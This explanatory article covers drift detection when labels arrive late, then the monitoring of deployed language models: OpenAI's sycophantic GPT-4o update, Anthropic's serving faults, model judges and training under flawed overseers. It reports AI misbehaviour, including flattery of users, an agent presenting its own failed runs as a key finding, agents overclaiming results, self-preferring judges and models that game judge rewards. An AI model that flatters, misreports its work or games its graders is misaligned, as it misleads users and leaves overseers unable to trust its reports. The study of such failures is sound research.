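A better test would use streams with natural drift in which every label eventually arrived, such as a lender's records of loans that have all since fallen due. For each month, researchers could use the labels to calculate how much of the change in the model's loss came from real drift, and run a label-free detector on the inputs. If the reply is right, the detector should raise alarms much more often in months with harmful real drift than in other months. Adding features should also widen that difference and shrink the part of the change in loss that comes from real drift. If the alarm rates are about the same in both kinds of month, and extra features don't separate them, the lender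 can't rely on its inputs to show when the right answers have changed.

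## Does a drift detector beat a retraining schedule when labels are late?

A lender that can't rely on its inputs to show when the right answers have changed could ignore alarms and retrain on a schedule, such as on the first of every month. Such blind methods have the drawbacks that Gama and colleagues describe, but several researchers have since found that part of detectors' published success comes from something other than detecting drift. Late labels also make a quick alarm less useful, because the system can't train a new model until it has labels from after the change.

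### Why random alarms can raise accuracy

The Australian electricity data, on which DDM and D3 both did well, contain 45,312 half-hourly records. The task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall, and it falls in 58% of cases. If the labels were independent, a rule that repeats the last label would be right 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) found that this rule is right 85% of the time, because rises and falls come in long runs.

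Žliobaitė then imagined a detector that raises an alarm at random with probability ρ after each case. The model ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label has been more common since the last alarm. If ρ is 0, it always predicts a fall and scores 58%. If ρ is 1, it repeats the last label and scores 85%. Between these extremes, accuracy rises with the frequency of alarms, even though the alarms are unrelated to drift.

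A high score on these data is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. Žliobaitė collected 17 accuracies from other papers, and 11 were below the 85.3% that the last-label rule achieves. D3 scored 86.7% in its own published comparison, only 1.4 points above the rule.

*Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (Bifet, 2017) raised the same concern about judging detectors by the accuracy of the models they restart. Alencar and colleagues summarize the argument as follows: high accuracy may come from frequent retraining and hide a poor detector. Bifet's simple alternative restarts the model every N cases without a detector.

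In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) tested seven label-free detectors on 11 real streams. They recommend three, including D3 and IBDD. Only one stream had known drift dates, so they had to use accuracy after retraining as a measure, though they warn that it favours detectors that signal drift often.

Researchers still use the electricity data with immediate labels. *AIBL* (2026), for example, uses the data to test a learner that stores past cases, and reveals each label before the next prediction. When labels come late, the shortcut of repeating the last label disappears, as it did in Grzenda and colleagues' day-ahead test.

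### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. Most detectors split a window of data into an older and a newer part and compare the two, so their results depend on where they split it. Suppose the average of a measurement climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Wherever the detector splits those steps, the averages of the two parts differ by about 5, half the true change. If the split is near the end, the newer part's average is close to the latest values, but the older part's average combines values from most of the climb. A split near the start has the opposite effect.

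Their second argument is that people who run real streams usually can't check the alarms, because they don't know when drift occurred. Better accuracy after adding a detector doesn't prove that the detector found drift, since restarting the model at random can also improve accuracy.

A model's error rate can fall while drift continues. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) gives an example in which the line between two classes rotates at a constant speed. The learner updates continuously and gradually catches up, so its error rate falls even though the line is still rotating.

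These are good reasons to distrust claims about how many drifts a detector found. They matter less to an operator who only wants an accurate model at a reasonable cost, because the operator can use labels to check whether the model has become more accurate without knowing when the drift occurred.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared detectors with simpler methods on 11 streams. The streams had between 1,600 and 581,012 cases and included electricity prices, forest cover, insects and typing rhythms. The single models were naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as cases arrive). The table gives each method's median rank, where 1 is best.

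| Method | When it adapts | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | After every case, with detectors that replace failing trees | 2 |
| Aggregated Mondrian forest | After every case, without a detector | 3 |
| Ordinary random forest, all past data | On a schedule | 3 |
| Ordinary random forest, newest batch only | On a schedule | 4 |
| Single model with a detector (ten pairings) | After every case, with a restart after each alarm | 9 to 16 |
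| Naive Bayes with periodic restarts | After every case, with restarts on a schedule | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree with periodic restarts | After every case, with restarts on a schedule | 13 |
| Random forest trained on the first 100 cases | Never | 14 |

Model type mattered more than the detector. All four adapting forests ranked above every non-ensemble model, and two of those forests were ordinary batch learners retrained at fixed intervals.

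These results don't show that schedules beat detectors when the model is the same, because seven of the ten pairings ranked above the periodic restart of the same model, including all five with the Hoeffding tree. The schedules were also crude. On most streams, the single models restarted every 60 cases, which left the tree with very little data. On the two insect streams, a tree that restarted this often scored 40.0% and 33.3%, against 54.9% and 48.1% for one that never restarted.

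In these tests, the online forests could learn from each label immediately, while the two scheduled forests had to wait for the end of a batch. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore ran the online forests again with the same batches of 50 cases on eight of the streams, 500 on the insect streams and 5,000 on forest cover. The adaptive random forest's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.7% on forest cover and from 88.3% to 81.1% on electricity. One of the two scheduled forests now had the highest accuracy on each of the 11 streams.

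An operator wouldn't know in advance whether to train the forest on all past data or on the newest batch. Taken separately, the first option beat the adaptive forest on eight streams and the second beat it on seven. That is still a marked change for such a short delay. It is probably due in part to the loss of the last-label shortcut, which helps a lot on both electricity and forest cover.

### A bank with 38 days of delay

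Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, compared detectors and schedules under the delays at a real bank, BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. The bank's model accepts or refuses transactions. Labels take 10 days to arrive, and a new model then goes through 28 days of checks before the bank uses it. The bank's security rules forbid models that learn directly from live data.

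On the day a new model starts work, its newest training case is already 38 days old. If the bank retrains every p days, that age rises from 38 to 38 + p days before the next model takes over, so the average is

38 + p/2 days.

Retraining every 30 days gives an average delay of 53 days, and retraining every 10 days gives 43. Neither a schedule nor a detector can reduce the average below 38 days, because retraining has to wait for labels even if the detector doesn't need them.

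The data covered 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years. Simonetto and colleagues trained a random forest on the first 400,000 and tested it on the rest, about three and a half years' worth. They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. In this system, an MCC difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions.

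Schedules did best with up to seven retrainings over the whole test. Between seven and 22, neither approach had a clear advantage. Above 22, error-based detectors matched schedules while retraining less often. The best schedule retrained 136 times, or once every nine or ten days. HDDM-W, an error-based detector that gives recent errors more weight, scored higher with 32 retrainings, or about one every 40 days. With 28 days of checks for each model, about three of the schedule's models would be under review at any time.

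The gain in accuracy was tiny. The best detector had an MCC of 0.5871. The best schedule scored at least 0.5857, the average of all seven, so the detector's lead was at most 0.0014, or about 400 transactions in three and a half years. The comparison also favored the detector, because the best one was picked from over 100 settings and the best schedule from only seven. But the bank's main cost is putting new models into use, so 104 fewer retrainings would be a substantial saving even with no gain in accuracy.

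Tuning and the amount of training data mattered more than the choice between a detector and a schedule. In a test without delays, tuning the forest's settings once at the start raised MCC from 0.568 to 0.589 for a model retrained every 20,000 cases. Under the real delays, retraining on the latest 400,000 cases gave an MCC of 0.586, compared with 0.572 for the latest 50,000.

Simonetto and colleagues report that evaluations that ignore delays overestimate how well detectors counter drift by up to 39.86%. This figure presumably refers to the improvement in MCC over never retraining. It can't refer to MCC itself, because the best score was 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them, a difference of less than 1%. If so, retraining raised MCC by about 0.013 without delays but by less than 0.010 with them.

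The best method also depended on how long the delay was. Of the methods that offered some of the best trade-offs at 28 days, only schedules, HDDM-W and one detector that watches the inputs still did so both when the researchers halved the delay and when they doubled it, without retuning the detectors. The overall pattern was similar on 1.1 million loan requests from Lending Club, where error-based detectors did best when the system could retrain often.

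With the same delays on the electricity data, however, no schedule or detector beat the original model, which had trained on the first year of data and never changed. When the delays were shortened to one day for labels and nine for deployment, error-based detectors did best with 12 or more retrainings, but never retraining was still better than retraining fewer than 12 times. Prices that are 38 days old may be no better a guide to today's market than the first year's prices, in which case neither a better detector nor a better schedule will help.

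### Alarms that come 10,000 cases late

Alencar and colleagues tested the detectors themselves, including most of the well-known error-based ones and STUDD. They used seven synthetic streams of 100,000 cases, each with drifts at cases 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000. In one experiment every label arrived 10,000 cases late, and in another 99% of labels never arrived. They ran each combination 30 times.

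The table shows typical results for one stream, called Mixed, with late labels and sudden drifts.

| Detector | Alarms (four drifts) | Average cases from drift to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| HDDM-W | 4 | 10,010 |
| ADWIN | 4 | 10,032 |
| DDM | 4 | 10,074 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 70 | 68 |
| Wilcoxon test | 2,447 | Less than 1 |
| STUDD | 0 | None detected |

The first three detectors raised one alarm per drift, and needed only 10 to 74 cases to do so once labels from after the drift began to arrive. The rest of the delay was spent waiting for those labels.

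The Wilcoxon test, which compares the rankings of old and new values, appears to be the fastest detector because it raised an alarm every 41 cases on average, so one always fell close to each drift. Those quick alarms must have been coincidences, because Alencar and colleagues class the test among the detectors that need labels, and no label from after the drift could have arrived before they were raised.

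STUDD detects drift without labels, but it found none on this stream or on the two streams from the Agrawal generator. The Agrawal streams drift by changing the rule that assigns labels, which probably leaves the inputs unchanged. If so, no label-free detector could have done better than chance on them.

These results don't include a schedule, but they allow a rough comparison. In the earlier example of a 20-point jump in the error rate, a delay of 10,000 cases caused about 2,000 extra mistakes before any label could reveal the change. A detector that then needs 30 labelled cases adds 6 mistakes, while a schedule that retrains every 1,000 cases adds about 100, because the wait for the next retraining averages 500 cases. These figures assume that one retraining restores the old accuracy, which is a little generous to both methods because the first retraining after a drift has few new labels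 to learn from. The detector makes about 94 fewer mistakes than the schedule whether or not labels are late. That is 94% of the schedule's extra mistakes when labels are immediate, but less than 5% with the delay. The detector also retrains only four times in 100,000 cases, while the schedule retrains 100 times. So when labels are late, the main reason to use a detector is to retrain less often, as the bank's results also suggest.

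Missing labels made the detectors overlook drifts entirely, rather than find them late as they did when labels were delayed. With 99% of labels missing, most detectors still found all four drifts on the Mixed stream, but most found none on the Waveform stream. On the Agrawal streams, they typically found between none and three. A schedule would at least keep retraining when detectors miss a drift, though with only one new label for every hundred cases.

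Alencar and colleagues also report a high rate of false alarms when labels are missing, but counts such as DDM's roughly 380 alarms on the Mixed stream may be misleading. Many of the error-based detectors raised around 100 alarms for each drift they found, and labels in this experiment arrived on average once every 100 cases. An alarm probably stayed on until the next label arrived and was counted again for every unlabelled case in between. If so, these detectors raised roughly one separate alarm per drift.

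### How to score a detector

Such problems with counting are one reason for a common standard. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, propose one that gives a detector credit only for alarms close to a known drift. If a drift starts at time d_s and ends at d_e, a correct alarm must fall within

[d_s − δ_pre, d_e + δ_max],

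where δ_pre is how early an alarm may come and δ_max is how late. Any alarm outside this window is false, and a drift with no alarm in its window is a miss. The main measures are:

- **Precision:** the share of alarms that are correct.
- **Episode recall:** the share of drifts with at least one correct alarm, so that repeated alarms for the same drift count once.
- **Normalized detection time:** the average time from the start of a drift to its detection, divided by δ_max. It leaves out missed drifts, so it means little without the recall.
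- **False alarm rate:** the number of false alarms per fixed number of cases.

These measures would reveal the Wilcoxon test's false alarms. If each of the four drifts has a window of 2,500 cases, the windows cover 10% of the stream, so a detector that fires constantly has a precision of about 10%, regardless of its recall.

Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle a real dataset to remove any existing drift, then insert one change at a random point so that its date is known. They tune each detector on six datasets and test it on a seventh, so its settings aren't chosen on the test data. Shuffling also removes the runs of equal labels that make random alarms look useful. The table gives average F1 scores for three of the 14 methods after two kinds of sudden change. F1 combines precision and recall over alarms rather than individual predictions.

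| Detector | What it monitors | Features rearranged | One class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| GMA | Errors | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.98 | 0.00 |

ABCD(X) detected nearly every change in the features and none of the changes in the labels alone, as the proof about real drift implies. GMA detected every drift of both kinds, but more than 90% of its alarms were false. SEED had the highest score for relabelling, but that score was only 0.37, which is low given that every label in these tests arrived immediately.

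Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that immediate labels are often unrealistic, and their detection windows would need adjusting for late ones. With a δ_max of 2,500, all four of HDDM-W's alarms on the Mixed stream would count as false and all four drifts as missed, because each alarm came 10,010 cases after its drift. An operator might want that score, since the bank loses money during the wait whatever the cause. But a researcher comparing detectors should start the window when the first post-drift labels arrive. HDDM-W would then have perfect precision and recall, and a normalized detection time of 10/2,500, or 0.004. Reporting both scores would show how much of the delay a better detector could remove and how much only faster labels could.

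### Is the new model better than the old one?

A retraining schedule avoids false alarms and needs no tuning beyond its interval, but it depends on labels as much as a detector does. A lender that retrains every month still trains on loans it granted at least a year ago, and it never trains on the applicants it refused. A schedule also gives no warning between retrainings, but a label-free alarm can prompt a bank to phone cardholders the same day.

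Neither a drift detector nor a retraining schedule checks whether the new model is better than the old one. On the electricity data with labels delayed by 38 days, retraining on any schedule would have replaced a better model with a worse one. Retraining when a detector signaled drift would have done the same, but less often.

The operator can check by running both models on the same new cases and labeling only those where they disagree. This takes fewer labels than measuring each model's accuracy, because cases where the models agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the bank picks 1,000 payments at random and the models disagree on 50. Investigators need to phone only those 50 cardholders. If the new model was right about 35 payments and the old one about 15, the new one is more accurate by (35 − 15)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.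 The calls don't show how accurate either model is overall.

The 28 days of checks at BGL BNP Paribas would be a good time to compare the two models. Labels arrive within 10 days, so by the end of the period the bank has labels for about 9,600 transactions from the first 18 days, and neither model has trained on them. Unless the lender waits another year, it can compare its models only on old loans that it kept out of the training data. That comparison shows which model would have been better for last year's borrowers.

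## What replaces the label when a language model is in use?

When two fraud models disagree about a payment, investigators can phone the cardholder to find out which is right. A large language model, which writes text in reply to whatever a user types, often produces answers that can't be checked this way. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a landlord, it could write hundreds of different good letters and hundreds of bad ones. There is no single correct text to compare the reply with, so an overseer (the person or system that judges whether an answer is right) has to assess it against some standard.

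The score then depends on the standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own work, such as designing charts and planning experiments. The two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees, but Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted the same work. The models therefore score 65% if the label is the share of requirements met, and zero if the label is whether Epoch could use the work without revision.

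### Has the model changed, or the world?

A bank's fraud model stays the same until the bank retrains it. A business that uses a language model through another company's servers has less control, because the maker can change the model at any time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch.

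Old labels are enough to detect a change of this kind. The operator keeps a fixed list of questions with known answers, reruns it regularly and compares the scores. Because the list stays the same, a drop larger than chance would explain must come from the model or the systems that run it.

The same list can't detect a change in the world. Suppose a tax rate rises from 20% to 22% in January, but the list still gives 20% as the correct answer. An unchanged model keeps giving the old rate and is still marked correct. If the maker then updates the model with the new rate, the score falls and the operator gets an alarm, even though the model has become more accurate. To correct the list, someone has to look up the new rate, and that is a new label.

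What users ask also changes. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A label-free detector could pick up a shift in topics like this, since it is a change in P(X). But a list of questions from the year before would include few such requests, so testing the model on it would show little about how well the model handles them.

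### How soon does the truth arrive?

Some of a language model's work does get a true label. A mathematical proof written in a formal language gets one immediately, because a program checks every step. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof of about 15,000 pages. People still have to confirm that the formal definitions and the theorem mean what mathematicians intend, but they don't have to check the steps of the proof.

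Code takes longer to label because some faults appear only in use, even though tests can run within minutes of someone writing a program. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such fault in Claude Code, the company's programming tool built around its Claude models. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the tool cleared it at every later turn of the session, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, so it was in effect labeled as working until use revealed the fault. Anthropic fixed it on April 10, 15 days after the release. Cabral and colleagues found the same pattern in software projects, where defective changes often entered the training data labeled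 as clean.

Research can take months to prove right or wrong. Evaluators can shorten the wait by choosing a problem that people have already solved in work the model has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye warn that AI "will claim otherwise", so an agent's own report is a poor substitute for the result. Hong and colleagues describe an example from Epoch's tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

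Labels for advice may never arrive. A person who leaves a job because a chatbot recommended it won't find out what would have happened if they had stayed. The label is partly censored, as it is for a refused loan applicant, because the model's answer influences which outcome is observed.

An operator could use the quick labels from mathematics and code as an early warning for other tasks. This should catch a fault that affects all answers, such as severe damage to the model, but it won't catch a change that affects only how the model treats people who ask for advice.

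### Users liked the flattery

OpenAI made a change of that kind in April 2025, with an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

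Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations and an A/B test had both looked good. The offline evaluations test a model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, personality and other subjects, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and liked it. OpenAI judges such tests by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use the product. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

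Ratings were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had also used them to train the model. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Ratings can rise as quality falls. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If 80% of answers are good, the approval rate is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 80%. After an update, only 70% of answers are good, but the bad ones are now flattering enough to get a thumbs-up 90% of the time too, so approval rises to 90%. A larger A/B test would measure the approval rate more precisely but still wouldn't detect the drop in quality.

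*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the incident, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The user's rating replaces the label and arrives within seconds, but it doesn't measure the effects of bad advice, which may take months to appear.

User feedback did help after the release. OpenAI lists it, along with early usage and internal monitoring, among the signals that revealed the problem that weekend. Many more people were using the model by then, and they could explain what was wrong in a complaint, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. The experts' unease came earlier, though, and acting on it would have prevented the release.

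OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and deciding that problems with behavior could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users opt in to an early trial. The new tests use fixed questions to check for a known fault, so they should catch it if it returns. Catching an unfamiliar fault would again depend on someone noticing that the model felt wrong.

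### Evaluations missed what users noticed

Anthropic had a different problem in August and September 2025, when the trained models stayed the same but faults in the systems that ran them made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped:

- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. The share was about 0.8% at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers on August 29 raised it, and it reached 16% at its worst on August 31.
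- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a configuration error on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens (words or pieces of words) probable. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained syntax errors.
- **Dropped words.** A change to the code that picks each next token exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable token.

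Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and withdrew the other two changes between September 2 and 12. The last corrections reached all platforms on September 18.

The company's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong word may not change the final score. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers.

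Averages also hid the routing fault. If the model got 90% of test questions right on the correct servers and 70% on the wrong ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level, Anthropic would need about 550,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, and about 1,600 answers from each period would be enough. But an evaluation run only on servers that the fault didn't affect would miss it, however many questions it used.

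Users could notice the faults more easily because the harm was concentrated. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A person who gets ten bad answers in a row notices a fault that barely changes the average. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to find the faults. But when negative reports jumped on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

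Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check individual pieces of code against their specified output. His objection is a good one for the compiler fault, because engineers can check whether the system keeps the most probable token without judging the quality of any answer.

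In 2026, users again complained about a problem before tests detected it. The fault that cleared Claude's reasoning was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse between March 4 and April 20. Another was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

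In the third change, Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort to make it faster, knowingly accepting slightly worse results. Its evaluations had correctly measured the drop, but no test with fixed answers could have measured whether users preferred speed or better answers. Users then made it clear that they would rather wait for better answers.

All of these incidents were changes in the model or its surroundings, which fixed questions can in principle detect. They went unnoticed because the companies asked too few questions, asked the wrong ones or ran them in the wrong place. User reports helped reveal some of what the questions missed, but slowly. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026 and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

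### Can another model supply the label?

People can read only a tiny share of a popular chatbot's answers, so operators often use another language model to grade them. This model can grade every answer within seconds, including answers to questions that aren't on a fixed list. Its grade is a substitute label, like a user's rating, but it is hard to tell when the grade is wrong.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges' grades with those of people who had marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. How well a judge graded answers to a question depended strongly on whether it could answer the question itself. High average agreement can hide this. If a judge can solve 80% of the questions, and agrees with people on 95% of answers to those and 60% of answers to the rest, its overall agreement is 88%, even though it is least reliable on the questions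 where the operator most needs help.

One recommended remedy is to give the judge a correct answer written by a person. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more when given such answers than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given answers written by models. Today's judges can solve far more questions than either of those models, but operators also need them to grade harder work. The remedy also brings back the problem of missing labels, because a human reference answer is itself a label, and someone has to write one for each new question.

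Models may also share mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict. In simplified form, the measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 94% instead, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Both models are then wrong on 7% of the questions, and each is wrong alone on 3%. If one model graded the other against its own answers, it would miss seven of the other's ten mistakes per hundred questions, compared with one if their mistakes were independent.

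Goel and colleagues found that models' errors have become more alike as the models have become more capable, and that judge models give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own. If a maker replaces a model with an equally good one whose errors are less like the judge's, the scores may therefore fall and set off a false alarm.

The extreme case is a model that judges its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and could be more biased. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that models in Epoch AI's second round of tests also preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but an operator who had asked the models instead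 of grading by hand might have concluded that they could replace the staff.

Hong's results also show the limits of fixed questions. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% under hand grading and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index would therefore show little of the change in quality if someone switched from one to the other. The hand-graded sample is small, however. The first round had only 11 tasks with one attempt at each (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few unlucky attempts could move an average considerably.

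Model judges also have difficulty with professional judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test, which anyone can mark with an answer key. When another language model graded their work, its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. This was a single exam, but it included legal reasoning of a kind that has no answer key.

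### What a flawed judge can still catch

A monitor can detect that a model's answers have become worse without measuring exactly how good they are. Even a judge that always scores too high can be used for this, because the same bias affects the scores before and after the change. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* lists continuous monitoring at low cost among the main attractions of model judges, even though their verdicts can vary with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers.

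Suppose a judge approves 85% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the share of good answers falls from 80% to 60%, the approval rate falls from 74% to 63%. With 2,000 verdicts a day, the standard error of the difference between two days is about 1.5 points, so an 11-point fall is easy to detect. At a cent per verdict, this costs $20 a day. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A 2-point fall in the share of good answers lowers the approval rate by only 1.1 points, and the operator would need about 25,000 verdicts in each period for an 80% chance of detecting it.

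The defence is strongest for sudden, serious faults in a model or its software, where a same-day alarm is very useful. Better judges should also catch more faults. When Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code changes behind the fault that cleared Claude's reasoning, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew these changes contained a bug, though, so the exercise didn't measure how many false alarms the newer model would raise in everyday use.

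An operator who knows how often the judge approves good and bad answers can also estimate the true share of good answers, using Lipton and colleagues' correction for changed class frequencies. The correction is valid only if both rates stay the same, which isn't true after the flattering update. If the operator still uses the old rates of 90% and 40% when approval reaches 90%, the estimated share of good answers is (0.90 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 100%, which is even further from the true share of 70% than the approval rate is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* allows separate error rates for different kinds of answer, which would help if the operator knew to treat flattering answers as a separate kind.

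The operator can make sure that the judge hasn't changed by fixing its version and regularly testing it on a stored set of answers that people have already graded. People also have to grade a random sample of new answers to find out whether the judge still grades those correctly. Prediction-powered inference can then combine these human labels with the judge's grades. A second judge can also help, because if the two disagree, at least one is wrong.

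A judge can still miss changes in the world. If it learned the old tax rate from the same kind of data as the model, it will mark 20% as correct all year. It can catch the mistake once a person gives it the new rate or it finds the rate on the tax authority's website. That search is quick and easy, but if the question is whether a new medical treatment works, there may be nothing to find until the trials end.

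## Can a model be corrected by overseers who cannot check its answers?

Once a medical trial ends, people can see whether a judge was right about the treatment. Some verdicts are never confirmed this way. If a model writes a proof or a research plan that its overseer can't check, the overseer can still label it right away, but the label may be wrong. Waiting doesn't make the label more accurate, and the mistakes probably favour answers that look right.

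*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with imperfect checkers. One study tested a checker without an answer key. As the models it checked became stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An overseer's error rate on easy work may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on hard work.

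### Random and consistent mistakes

Suppose a model has two methods for answering a certain kind of question. The careful method is right 80% of the time and the slick one 50% of the time, and the model uses the careful one for 90% of questions. An overseer approves or rejects each answer, and retraining strengthens whichever method is approved more often.

If the overseer's mistakes are random, Gupta and Joshi's formula gives the approval rate of each method:

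approval = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · accuracy,

where ρ₊ is the share of wrong answers that the overseer approves and ρ₋ the share of right answers that the overseer rejects. If both are 30%, the careful method gets 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% approval and the slick one 50%. The gap between them has shrunk from 30 points to 12, so detecting it takes about seven times as many verdicts. With enough verdicts, though, retraining still favours the careful method.

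Now suppose the overseer's only mistake is to approve 80% of the slick method's wrong answers. The slick method then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% approval, compared with 80% for the careful method.

| | Random mistakes | Consistent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts before retraining | 30% | 4% |
| Approval of the careful method | 62% | 80% |
| Approval of the slick method | 50% | 90% |
| Method that retraining favours | Careful | Slick |
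| Model's accuracy after retraining | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong verdicts after retraining | 30% | 40% |

The overseer who was wrong 4% of the time does far more damage than the one who was wrong 30% of the time. Collecting more verdicts makes the wrong choice more certain. Overall approval still rises from 81% to 90%, so an error-based detector that used these verdicts as labels would record an improvement.

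*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained two small models on sums with decimals by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the habits behind a model's rewarded answers. Because a program supplied the correct totals, they could plant errors in the rewards and still measure true accuracy. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did consistently rejecting right answers of a certain form. Consistently approving wrong answers made accuracy stall or collapse. By Gupta and Joshi's account, accuracy reached 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% with one planted pattern of wrong approvals and 0.6% with another. A run could collapse even when wrong approvals were rare at the start.

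Random errors can also be harmful. In another study in the review, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. A different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used the errors a judge model made on its own instead of planting them. The judge saw a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution but no answer key. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) after 150 training steps.

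| Source of the reward | Accuracy, before → after | Judge's approval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| True answers | 61% → 65% | none |

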